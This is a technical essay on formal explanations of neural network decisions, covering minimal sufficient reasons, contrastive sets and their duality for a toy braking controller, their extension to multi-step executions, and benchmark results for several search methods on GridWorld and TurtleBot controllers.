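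If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, the minimal reasons and the minimal contrastive sets swap. The only minimal reason is {x1, x2}, and the minimal contrastive sets are {x1} and {x2}, because the vehicle goes if either sensor stops detecting the obstacle. The two versions of the controller have different minimal reasons, although their Shapley values from an all-zero baseline are the same.

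*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* traces the duality to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty devices. Reasons correspond to what Reiter calls conflicts, which are minimal sets of components that cannot all be working, given what the device did. Contrastive sets correspond to diagnoses, which are minimal sets of components whose failure would explain the fault.

The duality also gives a way to find a minimum reason, which deletion doesn't guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's algorithm starts with an empty list of contrastive sets. In each round, it computes a smallest hitting set of the list and uses a query to check whether this set is a reason. If the query returns a counterexample, the features on which it differs from v form a new contrastive set, which the algorithm adds to the list. If the query is UNSAT, the hitting set is a reason and the algorithm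 stops. Every reason has to hit every set on the list, so none can be smaller than this one.

For the vehicle, the first candidate is the empty set. The solver might return (0,0,1), which adds {x1, x2} to the list. The next candidate is a single sensor, such as {x1}, for which the query returns UNSAT. On larger networks, this method can take far more queries than deletion.

### Reasons and scores as claims

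A sufficient reason is a claim about every input that matches v on E, so a single counterexample refutes it. For example, the input (0,0,1) refutes the claim that {x3} forces braking.

No input could refute the claim that "the lidar has an importance of 0.5". The lidar's score in state (1,1,1) ranged from 0 to 0.5 depending on the method and its settings, and every score was correct for its settings. Arithmetic can settle a more specific claim, such as "the lidar's Shapley value for f, from an all-zero baseline, is 0.5". But an engineer usually wants to know how the controller would behave, for instance whether it would still brake if the lidar failed, and can't learn that from the score without a rule for interpreting it. Reading 0.5 as "the vehicle would not have braked without the lidar" would be right for the controller that needs both sensors but wrong for the original one.

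Sufficient reasons also depend on which values the free features may take. In the talk *Formal XAI*, Bassan distinguishes three ways to set them: replace them with a fixed baseline, sample them from a distribution, or choose them adversarially to try to change the decision. A solver carries out the adversarial version exhaustively. The other two are weaker tests. With a baseline of (1,1,0), even the empty set passes, because the vehicle brakes on the baseline itself. If we fix only the low battery and make each sensor equally likely to read 0 or 1, the vehicle brakes three times out of four.

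Shih and colleagues describe a related method, anchors, as a probabilistic extension of their explanations. An anchor is a set of features that makes the decision very likely to stay the same, whereas a sufficient reason makes it certain. How much this difference matters depends on what happens in the exceptions, which for a braking controller could include the state in which it fails to stop.

### Which reason is the reason?

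An engineer who asks why the vehicle braked in state (1,1,1) gets "because of the camera" or "because of the lidar", depending on the order in which a program tested the features. Both answers are correct, but either alone is misleading, because someone who sees only {x1} could easily conclude that covering the lidar would have prevented the braking.

In larger models, a single decision can have many minimal reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict US House members' party from 16 votes. Its decision that one member was a Republican has 30 minimal reasons. The two shortest contain nine votes each, so choosing the shortest reason still leaves a tie.

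*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* treats disagreement between explanations as unsurprising, since a decision can have several correct ones. This reasonably justifies a difference between two proved reasons, but it gives the engineer no basis for choosing which one to act on. It also does not justify disagreement between methods whose explanations have not been proved.

One solution is to report all the minimal reasons. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) joins them with "or" and calls the result the complete reason, which is unique up to logical equivalence. For the vehicle in state (1,1,1), the complete reason is "x1 = 1 or x2 = 1". The order of deletion no longer matters, and the engineer can see that the sensors are redundant.

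An algorithm can use the duality to list the reasons. It picks a set of features and checks whether the set is a reason. If it is, the algorithm shrinks it to a minimal reason and then skips every set that contains that reason. If it isn't, the features outside the set are contrastive. The algorithm shrinks them to a minimal contrastive set and then skips every set that shares no feature with it. For the vehicle, no candidates remain once the algorithm has found {x1}, {x2} and the contrastive set {x1, x2}. For the Republican, the complete list would be correct, but few people would want to read 30 combinations of at least nine votes each.

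Some of these reasons may be redundant. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons.

A shorter answer is to report which features occur in the minimal reasons. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if it occurs in every minimal reason, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. In state (1,1,1), the two sensors are relevant, the battery is irrelevant and no feature is necessary. In the vehicle's second state, (1,0,1), the only minimal reason is {x1}, so the lidar is necessary.

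A single query that frees one feature and fixes all the others decides whether that feature is necessary. If the action can change, the other features are not a sufficient reason, and by monotonicity neither is any subset of them, so the feature is necessary. If the action can't change, the other features contain a minimal reason, so the feature is not necessary. Deciding whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it occurs in some minimal reason, can be much harder because it may require a search through many sets. The duality helps a little, since a feature is relevant exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive set.

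These labels are useful to an auditor, who may care more about whether a sensitive feature occurs in any reason than about which reason a program returns. Both sensors are relevant in state (1,1,1), but the label alone doesn't show that either one would be enough. Scores derived from the reasons have the same limitation. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution, which adds importance scores to the features in abductive explanations. If the score is the share of minimal reasons that contain a feature, each sensor gets 0.5 and the battery gets 0.

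*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) concludes that better explanations need not be minimal, although people often prefer shorter ones. In one of its examples, a man finds his milk gone and knows that at least one of two roommates drank it, and that either could have emptied the carton. The vehicle's two sensors are a similar case. "Both sensors detected an obstacle, and either would have been enough" is longer than either minimal reason, but it is probably what the engineer wanted to know.

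The objection therefore counts against programs that present one minimal reason as the whole explanation. It does not make any of the reasons false.

### Reasons that hold only near the input

Letting the free features take any value at all is a demanding requirement. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes a common criticism that reasons over entire domains can be too large or uninformative. Many researchers therefore let the free features vary only within a perturbation domain, often a small region around v. For a region of radius ε, the definition becomes

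∀x: [ xi = vi for every i in E, and ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε ] → N(x) = c,

where ‖x − v‖ is the distance between x and v. Monotonicity, the deletion algorithm and the duality all carry over. The queries also become ordinary robustness queries with some of the features fixed. An engineer can therefore use existing tools that search for adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs that change the decision, provided the tool finds one whenever one exists.

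Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a classifier over three real-valued features that outputs 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1,1,1), the only reason over the whole domain consists of all three features, because changing any one of them far enough changes the output. If the changes to all the features may add up to at most 1, {x1} is enough, because with x1 fixed at 1, x2 + x3 can't exceed 3, which is below 4.

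The braking controller behaves less predictably. Suppose that its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and that each free feature may move at most ε from its value in (1,1,1). The minimal reasons are then:

| ε | Minimal reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | the empty set |
| 0.78 | {x1}, {x2}, {x3} |
| 1 | {x1}, {x2} |

At ε = 0.76, no permitted change makes the vehicle go, so nothing has to stay fixed. The decision is robust within that region, but this does not mean that the sensors are irrelevant. At ε = 0.78, both sensors can fall to 0.22. If the battery input stays at 1, f is 0.54 and the vehicle still brakes. If the battery input also falls to 0.22, f drops to about 0.46 and the vehicle goes. Fixing the battery input is therefore enough to force braking at this ε. Over the full range, however, the battery input has no effect on the decision when the inputs are all 0 or 1, and it belongs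 to no minimal reason for this state.

A reason for a large region is also a reason for a smaller one, though it may no longer be minimal. As the radius grows, the number of minimal reasons can rise or fall. In the table it falls from three to two, which contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that it never falls. One of their own examples also contradicts the remark.

The radius changes what the explanation means. Over the whole domain, a reason shows which values force the action no matter what else the controller receives. Within a small region, it shows which values must stay fixed to rule out adversarial examples close to this input. A small region may suit an engineer worried about sensor noise, but not one worried about a camera that fails completely and reads 0.

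Choosing ε is somewhat like choosing how local a LIME fit should be, but once the radius is fixed, a single counterexample within the region would refute the reason. Even a reason that holds over the whole domain can cover few inputs if its features are continuous. For example, a reason that contains a TurtleBot lidar reading of 0.43 covers only inputs in which that reading is exactly 0.43. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that explanations can use sets of values instead of single ones, so a reason could specify a range of distances.

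## What it means to explain a sequence of actions

An explanation of why the vehicle braked twice should account for how its first action affects the inputs it can receive at the second step. Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that researchers should treat explaining sequences of decisions as one general problem, instead of working on it separately in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics.

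The two formal definitions from 2023, one from reinforcement learning and one from planning, differ in which facts an explanation may use. Bassan and colleagues allow features from every step, while Selvey and colleagues allow only facts about the state in which the sequence starts.

### Reasons with features from every step

Take a k-step execution with states s1, …, sk and actions a1, …, ak. A candidate reason is a list E = (E1, …, Ek), where each Ei is a set of features of the i-th state and may be empty. In Bassan and colleagues' definition, E is a reason for the k actions if

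∀u1, …, uk: [ T(ui, N(ui), ui+1) for every i < k, and ui agrees with si on Ei for every i ≤ k ] → [ N(ui) = ai for every i ≤ k ].

The states u1, …, uk can be any k states. The first condition keeps only the runs that the transition relation allows, given the controller's action at each step, and the second keeps only those that match the recorded execution on the features in E. In every run that meets both conditions, the controller must choose the same k actions as in the recorded execution, in the same order. If k is 1, there are no transitions and the formula becomes the definition for a single decision.

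Fixing every feature at every step leaves only the recorded execution, so at least one reason always exists. A reason is still a reason after more features are added to it. "Minimal" and "minimum" mean the same as they do for single decisions, except that features are counted over all the steps. A solver can check a candidate reason with a single query on an unrolled network, which has one copy of the original network per step and uses the transition relation as constraints between the copies.

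The recorded execution always meets a reason's conditions, so a reason can't hold merely because no execution meets them. This relies on a correct transition relation. If the relation wrongly ruled out the recorded execution, fixing every feature would leave no executions, and the full set of features would count as a reason for any sequence of actions.

The formula does not require u1 to be an initial state, so a reason must hold for runs that start in any state. This is safe but can make the reason longer than necessary. It makes no difference for the braking vehicle, because any of its eight states can be the initial one.

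### The braking vehicle over two steps

In the recorded execution, the vehicle brakes in (1,1,1) and again in (1,0,1). The simplest approach is to explain each step separately and join the results. The lidar reading is a minimal reason for each braking, which gives ({x1}, {x1}). This is a reason for the sequence, but not a minimal one. The first lidar reading alone is enough, because braking keeps the reading at 1, so the vehicle brakes again.

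| Candidate | Is it a reason? | A run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| ({x1}, {x1}) | Yes, but not minimal | |
| ({x1}, ∅) | Yes, and minimum | |
| ({x2}, {x1}) | Yes, minimal but not minimum | |
| ({x2}, ∅) | No | (0,1,1) BRAKE, then (0,0,1) GO |
| (∅, {x1}) | No | (0,0,1) GO, then (1,0,1) BRAKE |

In the reason ({x2}, {x1}), the camera reading explains the first braking and the lidar reading explains the second. The last two rows of the table show that both readings are necessary. The camera can lose the obstacle at the second step without the lidar reading, and without the camera reading, the vehicle might have gone at the first step and met a new obstacle at the second. In a similar example from Bassan and colleagues, the transition relation of their toy network keeps the third input constant, so fixing that input at the first step is enough for both steps.

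Constraints can also shorten explanations of single decisions. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together, so the reason "drug A was prescribed and drug B was not" can be shortened to "drug A was prescribed". They prove that every reason found without using the constraints contains a reason found using them.

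Gorji and Rubin explain the formula "if the constraints hold, then the decision is c", and Bassan and colleagues' definition has the same if-then form. Gorji and Rubin also consider replacing "if … then" with "and", which treats impossible cases as counterexamples and gives the longest reasons. For the vehicle, the sequence (1,1,1), (0,0,1) would then be a counterexample to ({x1}, ∅), although it cannot occur. The only minimal reason would be ({x1}, {x1}).

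Contrastive sets also extend to several steps. A list C = (C1, …, Ck) is contrastive if

∃u1, …, uk: [ T(ui, N(ui), ui+1) for every i < k, and ui agrees with si on every feature outside Ci for every i ≤ k ] and [ N(ui) ≠ ai for some i ≤ k ].

In the vehicle's second state taken alone, {x1} is contrastive, because the vehicle goes if the lidar stops detecting the obstacle. Over two steps, (∅, {x1}) is not contrastive, because the first braking keeps the lidar reading at 1. There are two minimal contrastive sets:

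- ({x1}, {x1}). If the lidar reads 0 at the first step, the camera still makes the vehicle brake. The lidar then has to read 0 at the second step too, where the camera detects nothing, and the vehicle goes.
- ({x1, x2}, ∅). If neither sensor detects an obstacle at the first step, the vehicle goes. After GO any state can follow, including the recorded (1,0,1).

The hitting-set duality still holds, by the same proof, with allowed runs in place of inputs. The first lidar reading belongs to both contrastive sets, so it hits both on its own. Without it, a reason needs the second lidar reading to hit one set and the first camera reading to hit the other. These are the two minimal reasons in the table.

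### Reasons from the initial state only

Selvey and colleagues define a state as an assignment of values to a finite set of variables, such as a person's location or whether she has cash. A partial state assigns values to only some of them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the policy can choose it, and effects, which give certain variables new values. All other variables stay as they were. The starting state s therefore determines everything that follows, including the first n actions of the policy π, written πⁿ(s). A partial state z explains the actions a1, …, an if

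∀s: [ s agrees with z ] → πⁿ(s) = a1, …, an.

Later states enter this formula only through the effects of the actions. We compute z2, which contains what we know after the first action, by replacing the values in z that a1 changes, adding any values a1 sets that z does not include, and keeping the rest. Applying a2 to z2 in the same way gives z3, and so on.

Selvey and colleagues prove that z explains the whole sequence exactly when z explains a1, z2 explains a2, and so on through the last action. One direction is straightforward. If every partial state explains its action, then from any starting state that agrees with z, the policy chooses a1, which leads to a state that agrees with z2. The policy then chooses a2, and the same reasoning applies to each later action.

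For the other direction, suppose z explains the sequence, and take any state that agrees with z2. We can undo a1 to find an earlier state that agrees with z and leads to this one. From the earlier state the policy chooses a1 and then a2, so it must choose a2 in the later state. The same argument works for later steps.

In one example, a driver called Yvette is going on holiday and has to take a toll road. She can pay cash at the gate or buy a weekly pass online. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home with neither cash nor a pass. Under her policy, she drives towards her destination if she is past the gate or has cash or a pass. Otherwise, she drives to a cash machine. Once there, she withdraws cash if it is sunny and buys a pass online if it is not. In this case she drives to the machine, withdraws cash, drives to the gate, pays and drives on.

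To find a minimal explanation, Selvey and colleagues try removing one fact at a time:

1. Without "Friday", the policy still chooses the same actions, so the day can go.
2. Without "sunny", Yvette still drives to the cash machine. Carrying the remaining facts forward puts her at the machine with no cash, no pass and unknown weather. If it is raining, she buys a pass, so "sunny" has to stay.
3. The facts that she is at home and has neither cash nor a pass also have to stay.

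An explanation of the first action alone would leave out the weather, because the weather affects only the second action. Her being at the cash machine also affects the second action, but it is not in the explanation because driving there makes it true. The second lidar reading is missing from ({x1}, ∅) for a similar reason.

Seeing the weather in an explanation would also make an engineer suspicious. Selvey and colleagues suggest that a network whose explanations include the weather may have learned to avoid trips to the cash machine in the rain. But on a rainy day, the policy in the example sends Yvette to the machine before having her buy a pass, which she could have bought at home.

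### Can a reason come from the future?

Bassan and colleagues' definition lets a later state help explain an earlier action. This causes no problem in the original braking example, because (∅, {x1}) is not a reason there, but a small change to the transition relation makes it one. The following example is not from either paper.

Suppose that the lidar always reads 0 after GO, perhaps because it switches off while the vehicle moves and needs a moment to restart. Braking still leaves the reading unchanged. If the lidar reads 1 at the second step, the vehicle must have braked at the first step, and it brakes again at the second because of that reading. So (∅, {x1}) is now a reason for both actions. It has only one feature, so it is a minimum reason, as is ({x1}, ∅), and a program that looks for the shortest reason could return either.

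This explanation is reasonable for the second action, but it gets the order of events wrong for the first, since the controller had already braked when the second reading arrived. The part about the first action also holds for any network, because a lidar reading of 1 at the second step means that the vehicle braked at the first.

Suppose the network brakes exactly when the battery is low and ignores both sensors. The battery is low at both steps of the recorded execution, so this network also brakes twice. One minimal reason is ({x3}, {x3}), the two battery readings. Another is (∅, {x1, x3}), in which the second lidar reading forces the first braking and the second battery reading forces the second. A provably correct minimal reason thus includes the lidar, which the network never uses. Explaining the first braking by the second lidar reading would fail a randomisation test like the one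 Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps.

Bassan and colleagues state a lemma that a minimal contrastive set contains no features from steps after the first action it can change. The same network provides a counterexample. If the battery is not low at the first step, the vehicle goes, and the lidar then has to read 0 at the second step. The first action can therefore change only if the second lidar reading is free to change too. This makes ({x3}, {x1}) a minimal contrastive set, and it includes a feature from the second step although it can change the first action.

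### Positions that record past moves

The example of a lidar that switches itself off is less contrived than it may seem, because many controllers receive inputs that record their own past actions, including those in both of Bassan and colleagues' benchmarks. In GridWorld, a robot moves up, down, left or right on a 10 × 10 grid, and its inputs include its own coordinates, scaled so that each move changes one of them by 0.1. If we fix the robot's coordinates in two successive states, we can work out the move from the difference between them, whatever network chose it.

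Two coordinates can be enough to determine several moves. Suppose the robot's horizontal coordinate is 0.1 in the first state and 0.6 in the sixth. It has made five moves, and no move can add more than 0.1, so all five must have been to the right, whatever network controls the robot. Only the sixth action still needs an explanation that involves the network. TurtleBot's inputs have the same property when it turns on the spot. The angle to the target rises with a left turn and falls with a right turn, so two successive angles show which way it turned.

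In one example, Bassan and colleagues give a minimum reason for an eight-step run in GridWorld. It contains five of the 64 input values, namely some of the location inputs from the first step and one input from the sixth. They call it a meaningful insight that these values keep the robot on its path whatever the other sensors read. The claim is true of the system, but how much it explains depends on what the sixth-step input does. That input may supply information that the controller uses from then on, or it may partly record where the first five moves led, and the definition of a minimum reason does not distinguish between these roles.

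### Correct, but not an explanation

A related problem arises with single decisions when features constrain each other. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when its first feature is 0. A constraint rules out inputs in which the first feature is 1 and the second is 0. If the second feature is 0, the first must be 0 too, so the second feature's value is a sufficient reason by itself for the output 1, although the classifier does not use that feature. Cooper and Amgoud call this reason logically correct but superfluous.

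They compare which possible inputs each reason covers, and discard a reason if another covers all the same inputs and more. Here the first feature is 0 in two possible inputs and the second is 0 in only one of those two, so they keep the first feature and discard the second.

We can try the same rule on runs of the vehicle whose lidar reads 0 after GO. The rule works for the network that brakes when the battery is low. The reason ({x3}, {x3}) covers eight possible two-step runs, and (∅, {x1, x3}) covers only four of those eight, so the rule discards the latter.

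The rule doesn't help with the original network, because the reasons ({x1}, ∅) and (∅, {x1}) cover the same 16 possible runs. The first covers the runs in which the lidar reads 1 at the first step, and the second covers those in which it reads 1 at the second step. A 1 at the second step implies a 1 at the first, because the second reading would be 0 after GO and braking preserves the reading. To separate the two reasons, a rule would have to depend on the order of the readings as well as on which runs each reason covers.

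Gorji and Rubin avoid part of the problem by considering only constraints on a classifier's inputs. A transition relation, however, has to connect the controller's output at one step to its input at the next. That connection makes ({x1}, ∅) possible and lets a later input reveal an earlier action.

Philosophers have dealt with a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, modern discussion of scientific explanation begins with the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential version is Carl Hempel's. This model explains an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts. A well-known objection is that we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but these don't explain why the flagpole is that tall. Like the shadow, the second lidar reading lets us deduce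 what happened, that the vehicle braked, but is no part of the reason it did.

An accident investigator whose log is missing its first record could use such a proof, since (∅, {x1}) establishes that the vehicle braked at the first step. But an engineer who wants to know why the controller braked needs information that was available to the controller at the time.

Causal methods make this distinction directly. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) explains agents' actions with structural causal models, which represent how each variable's value depends on others. If we set the second lidar reading to 0 in a causal model of the vehicle, the first action would stay the same because it does not depend on that reading. In one of the paper's user studies, participants preferred these explanations to those from existing heuristic methods.

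### Ruling out later readings

In Selvey and colleagues' definition, z contains only facts about the starting state, so facts about later states can't be reasons. We can apply the same restriction to the braking vehicle by requiring every set after the first to be empty. With the lidar that reads 0 after GO, ({x1}, ∅) still counts as an explanation, but (∅, {x1}) does not.

Under this restriction, a sequence of actions may have no reason when the environment is unpredictable. Suppose that the vehicle brakes in (0,1,1) and then again in (0,1,1), with only the camera detecting the obstacle both times. Even fixing the entire first state does not guarantee the second braking, because the camera could have lost the obstacle, so no reason from the initial state exists. If we allow features from every step, ({x2}, {x2}) is a reason. TurtleBot has the same problem because it receives one new lidar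 reading after each turn.

Selvey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the actions and the policy are deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same action and the same next state. When outcomes are random, they suggest explaining a finite tree of possible actions instead of a single sequence. They also assume the explainer has a symbolic model of what each action does. Engineers can often write such a model for a planning problem, but they may not be able to write one for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

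Another assumption is that an action's effects do not depend on the state. The definition would still make sense without this assumption, but the method of carrying facts forward would not work. If braking stopped the vehicle only on a dry road, and z did not mention the road, we could not say whether the vehicle had stopped. Selvey and colleagues also leave out background knowledge about which states are possible, though they note that it can greatly simplify explanations.

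Frenkel and Rutman Moshe instead allow a reason to include inputs from any step, but never the system's outputs. In their model, the environment can supply any input at any time, whatever the system did before, so a later input gives no information about an earlier output. To use this model for GridWorld, an engineer would have to treat the robot's coordinates as part of the system rather than as inputs from the environment.

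Another option is to keep Bassan and colleagues' definition but also require that, for every i, the sets E1, …, Ei are enough to force the first i actions. Each action must then follow from what the controller had received by the time it acted. Neither 2023 paper includes this condition in its definition, though one of Bassan and colleagues' algorithms works through the steps in order and returns only reasons that satisfy it. The condition excludes (∅, {x1}), because the empty set does not force the first braking, and the two coordinates that reveal five moves to the right. It still allows ({x2}, {x2}), so it can handle new readings that nobody could have predicted.

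A reason that meets the condition still meets it when features are added, so engineers can still find minimal reasons by deleting features. But the condition does not remove every superfluous reason. Cooper and Amgoud's example has only one decision, so nothing in it comes from the future, and the feature that the classifier ignores still counts as a reason.

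## Computing explanations over several steps

One query on an unrolled network is enough to check a candidate reason for a sequence of actions, but finding a minimal reason takes many queries. Deletion needs one query for every input at every step, so an eight-step run in GridWorld, where the controller has eight inputs, takes 64 queries, each on a network eight times the size of the original. The GridWorld controllers have two hidden layers of 8 neurons each. If all of these are ReLUs, one copy of the network has 2^16 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and eight copies have 2^128.

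Bassan and colleagues describe four ways to search for a reason. They differ mainly in how many copies of the network a query has to contain.

### Unrolling every step, or none

The most direct method treats the unrolled network as one large classifier whose input is all k states and whose output is the whole sequence of actions. Any algorithm for single decisions then applies, including deletion and the hitting-set algorithm for minimum reasons. For the vehicle that brakes in (1,1,1) and again in (1,0,1), deletion takes six queries. Starting with the first step, it returns ({x1}, ∅) if it tests the camera before the lidar, and ({x2}, {x1}) if it tests the lidar first.

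At the other extreme, a program can explain each step separately and join the results. Each query contains one copy of the network and no transition relation. The joined set is always a reason, because each part guarantees the action at its own step from any state, but it is often larger than necessary, as ({x1}, {x1}) was for the vehicle.

### Working forward

Bassan and colleagues' forward method uses the transition relation but still needs only one copy of the network per query:

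```
1  fix every input at every step
2  for each step i = 1, …, k:
3      for each input f of step i:
4          if freeing f cannot change action i, leave f free
5  return the inputs that are still fixed
```

When the program reaches step i, it has finished with the earlier steps, and every input after step i is still fixed. Line 4 can check only action i because of a lemma. If E is a reason that fixes every input after step i, then freeing some inputs of step i leaves the actions before step i unchanged, and can change a later action only if it also changes action i. This holds for later actions because, if the vehicle still takes the recorded action at step i, the controller then receives exactly the recorded inputs and so chooses the recorded actions.

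The query in line 4 is therefore:

∃u1, …, ui: [ T(uj, aj, uj+1) for every j < i, and uj agrees with sj on Ej for every j ≤ i ] and N(ui) ≠ ai.

The query contains only one copy of the network, at step i. For the earlier steps, the recorded action aj replaces N(uj). This doesn't change the query's answer, because E1 already forces a1, E1 and E2 together force a2, and so on. The query still contains the transitions up to step i, but in both of Bassan and colleagues' benchmarks these are simple equations and inequalities.

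If the forward method tests the camera before the lidar, it reduces the vehicle's first step to {x1}. At the second step, it tries to free the lidar reading. The transition relation keeps that reading at 1 after the vehicle first brakes, so the query is UNSAT and the method drops the reading from the explanation. It then drops the other two inputs as well, and the result is ({x1}, ∅).

To find a minimum reason, the same method must try every subset of inputs at each step. It continues to the next step with each subset that forces the action, and at the end it keeps the smallest combination. One step has 256 subsets in GridWorld and 512 in TurtleBot, so the number of combinations can grow very quickly.

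### When the forward method's answer is not minimal

Bassan and colleagues state that the forward method returns a minimal reason, but under their definition this is true only with an extra assumption. The following counterexample is not in their paper.

We test the inputs in the order x1, x2, x3 for the vehicle whose lidar always reads 0 after GO, using the same two recorded states.

| Step | Input tested | Answer | Result |
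|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 | UNSAT | free |
| 1 | x2 | SAT: (0,0,1) GO | stays fixed |
| 1 | x3 | UNSAT | free |
| 2 | x1 | SAT: (0,1,1) BRAKE, then (0,0,1) GO | stays fixed |
| 2 | x2 | UNSAT | free |
| 2 | x3 | UNSAT | free |

The method returns ({x2}, {x1}). But the previous section showed that (∅, {x1}) is already a reason for this vehicle, so the camera reading x2 is superfluous under the definition.

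In the second row, the solver's counterexample is (0,0,1). The vehicle goes in that state, so the lidar has to read 0 at the next step, but the second state is still fixed at (1,0,1), where the lidar reads 1. No complete two-step run contains this counterexample, and the query can't detect that because it covers only the first step.

The proof of the lemma has a related gap, because it assumes that if E is a reason for all k actions, then its first i sets are a reason for the first i actions. The reason (∅, {x1}) is a counterexample, since its first set, ∅, does not force the first braking.

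The minimality claim holds if the recorded next state can still follow any other action the controller might take. The original vehicle meets this condition because any state can follow GO. GridWorld doesn't, because a robot that moves up from its recorded square instead of right can't land on the next recorded square.

The forward method's answer is sound even without the assumption, because the method frees an input only after a proof. The answer is also minimal under the stricter condition at the end of the previous section, which requires each action to follow from what the controller had received by that step. If an input of step i stays fixed, the solver has found that action i could change without it, given everything fixed up to that step. With the same order of tests, unrolling would return (∅, {x1}), which is shorter but explains the first braking by a later input. I think most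 engineers would prefer the forward method's answer.

### Searching backward

The backward method collects contrastive sets and uses the hitting-set duality to find a minimum reason. Bassan and colleagues chose this approach because small changes to the input often change a neural network's output, so small contrastive sets tend to be easy to find.

The method takes each step in turn and begins by ignoring all the others. It looks for single inputs that can change the action at that step, then for pairs that contain no such input, and so on. It then checks whether the rest of the run permits the change, which gives one of three results:

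- The set is *independent* if the action can change even when the previous state is exactly as recorded.
- It is *dependent* if the action can change only when some inputs at the previous step change too. The method tries every possible set of inputs there, and then repeats the check one step further back.
- It is *spurious* if no change at earlier steps makes it possible, and the method discards it.

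In the original braking example, the second step, taken alone, has the minimal contrastive set {x1}. This set is dependent because the lidar can read 0 at the second step only if it also read 0 at the first. The method therefore extends the set to ({x1}, {x1}). If the transition relation always required the lidar to read 1 at the second step, {x1} would be spurious.

The search can stop when it reaches a state that can stay as recorded. Changes before that state can't affect anything after it, so a minimal contrastive set never includes them. This limits the number of network copies in a query to the number of steps the dependence spans. The worst case is still exponential in k, but the method saves time by skipping any set that contains a contrastive set it has already found. Computing the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, though existing optimisation solvers can do it in practice.

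The backward method can list sets that are not contrastive under Bassan and colleagues' definition. For the vehicle whose lidar reads 0 after GO, it lists ({x1, x2}, ∅), although the recorded second state cannot follow GO. This does little harm, because the extra set rules out (∅, {x1}) and the method instead returns ({x1}, ∅), which is equally short and gets the order of events right.

Missing a contrastive set is more serious, because the result may then not be a reason at all. Another example that is not in the paper shows that the published algorithm can miss one. Suppose the vehicle brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, and it brakes twice in (1,1,1). After BRAKE, the sensors either both read 1 or both read 0. After GO, any state can follow.

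1. Taken alone, the second step has the minimal contrastive sets {x1} and {x2}. The algorithm therefore skips the larger set {x1, x2}.
2. After braking, neither sensor can change without the other. A change in just one of them is possible only if the vehicle went at the first step, which requires a change in a first-step sensor reading.
3. Every contrastive set that the algorithm collects thus includes a sensor reading from the first step, and its answer is ({x1, x2}, ∅).
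4. This is not a reason. Both sensors can drop to 0 together at the second step, and the vehicle then goes.

A program could catch such errors by checking the final answer with the forward method's queries, one per step. If a query returns SAT, the inputs that differ from the recorded ones form a missing contrastive set. The program can add this set to its list and compute a new hitting set.

### Results on GridWorld and TurtleBot

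Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning. GridWorld's eight inputs are the robot's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and four sensor readings of how close the nearest obstacle is in each direction. The TurtleBot networks are larger, with 32 neurons per hidden layer instead of 8. All the methods used the same solver, Marabou.

The researchers recorded 100 GridWorld runs of 6 to 14 steps, ten from each of ten agents, and 100 TurtleBot runs of 6 to 8 steps, each from a different agent. They treated every prefix of a run (its first step, its first two steps, and so on up to the full run) as a separate execution, which gave 931 GridWorld executions and 647 TurtleBot executions. Since every run has at least six steps, 600 of the executions in each benchmark have six steps or fewer. The time limit was three hours per step, so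 an eight-step execution was allowed 24 hours.

The sizes in the table are the average number of inputs in a reason, with the largest in brackets.

| Search | GridWorld: time (s) | Size | Solved | TurtleBot: time (s) | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, unrolled | 304 | 33 (112) | 98% | 1,084 | 6 (12) | 91.2% |
| Minimal for each step, joined | 1 | 34 (97) | 99.9% | 1 | 24 (54) | 100% |
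| Minimal, forward | 1 | 18 (78) | 99.7% | 764 | 6 (10) | 97.1% |
| Minimum, unrolled | 405 | 14 (32) | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 (10) | 27.1% |
| Minimum for each step, joined | 4 | 35 (98) | 98.3% | 77 | 17 (37) | 100% |
| Minimum, forward | 1,396 | 7 (9) | 17.9% | 637 | 6 (11) | 28.8% |
| Minimum, backward | 39 | 7 (16) | 99.7% | 267 | 5 (10) | 96.8% |

Each method's times and sizes cover only the executions it solved. In the search for minimum reasons in GridWorld, unrolling solved about 277 of the 931 executions. Since 300 of the 931 have three steps or fewer, unrolling may have solved few longer ones. The backward method's average of 39 seconds includes nearly all the long executions, so comparing it with unrolling's 405 seconds understates the backward method's advantage. In Bassan and colleagues' breakdown by length, the backward method still finds reasons for longer executions where unrolling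 fails.

Explaining each step separately is fast but makes the combined explanation much longer. On TurtleBot, it is about four times as long as the forward method's. When TurtleBot turns, most of its lidar readings only shift by one position, so a method that ignores the transitions fixes the same reading repeatedly.

The forward method's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. On GridWorld, it took one second on average, compared with about five minutes for unrolling. On TurtleBot, it took 764 seconds, compared with 1,084 for unrolling, and the two methods' reasons were equally long on average. To keep the transition relation simple, the TurtleBot runs were limited to those in which every action, except perhaps the last, is a turn on the spot.

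Some of the GridWorld sizes are too large for the reasons to be minimal. The largest reason from unrolling contains all 112 inputs of a 14-step run, but the target never moves, so its coordinates need fixing at only one step. The forward method's maximum of 78 is also too high. Its queries use the recorded moves, so each of the four coordinates needs fixing at most once. With the four obstacle sensors at each of the 14 steps, the total should be at most 60.

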